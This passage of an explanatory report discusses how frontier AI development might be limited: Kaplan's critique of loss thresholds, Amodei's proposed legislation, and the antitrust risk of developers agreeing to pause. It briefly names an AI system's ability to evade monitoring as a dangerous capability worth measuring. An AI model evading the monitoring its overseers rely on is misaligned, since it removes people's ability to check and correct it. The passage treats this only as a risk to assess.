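A rule against going below a loss of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also objects that developers could shift the number by changing their training data or the format of the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Each company measures loss on its own code, so their figures can be compared only by how fast they fall. Kaplan would instead measure overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the actual dangers but harder to reduce to one number, and a developer close to a limit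 would have more room to dispute the result.

Amodei wants Congress to write such limits into law. He proposes risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators who work inside each company with employee-level access, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and rules on the pace of frontier development as a whole. He rejects a complete stop, partly because he fears authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. Such a law would put every American developer under the same limits, as a single project would, but would leave them free to criticise one another.

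### Whether developers may agree to slow down

Until Congress acts, developers who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some agreements as illegal "per se", without hearing the justification. A promise among competitors to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as per se illegal. Even a court that heard the safety argument might reject it. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition endangered the public.

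The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that Felstead discusses, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute, but companies have little reason to trust each other to pause. A binding contract with inspections and penalties would be much more effective, but those terms would be good evidence of an illegal agreement. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict its competitors.

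AI companies already face this legal risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September 2026 suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, but the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because leading companies could use a slowdown to keep smaller rivals from catching up. A narrow exemption covering only pauses after a failed independent test would be harder to abuse.

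Other cooperation carries less risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, shared computing power for safety work, and shared information about incidents and near misses. These would help developers prepare adequate safety methods sooner (M) without any promise to delay a product, but they would not give anyone the power to stop development.

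A statute could provide that power. If Congress required every developer to stop at a defined threshold, obeying would not be a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though in June he saw no sign that such a statute was imminent. The developers would also remain rivals, so each would have a reason to report another that kept training in secret.
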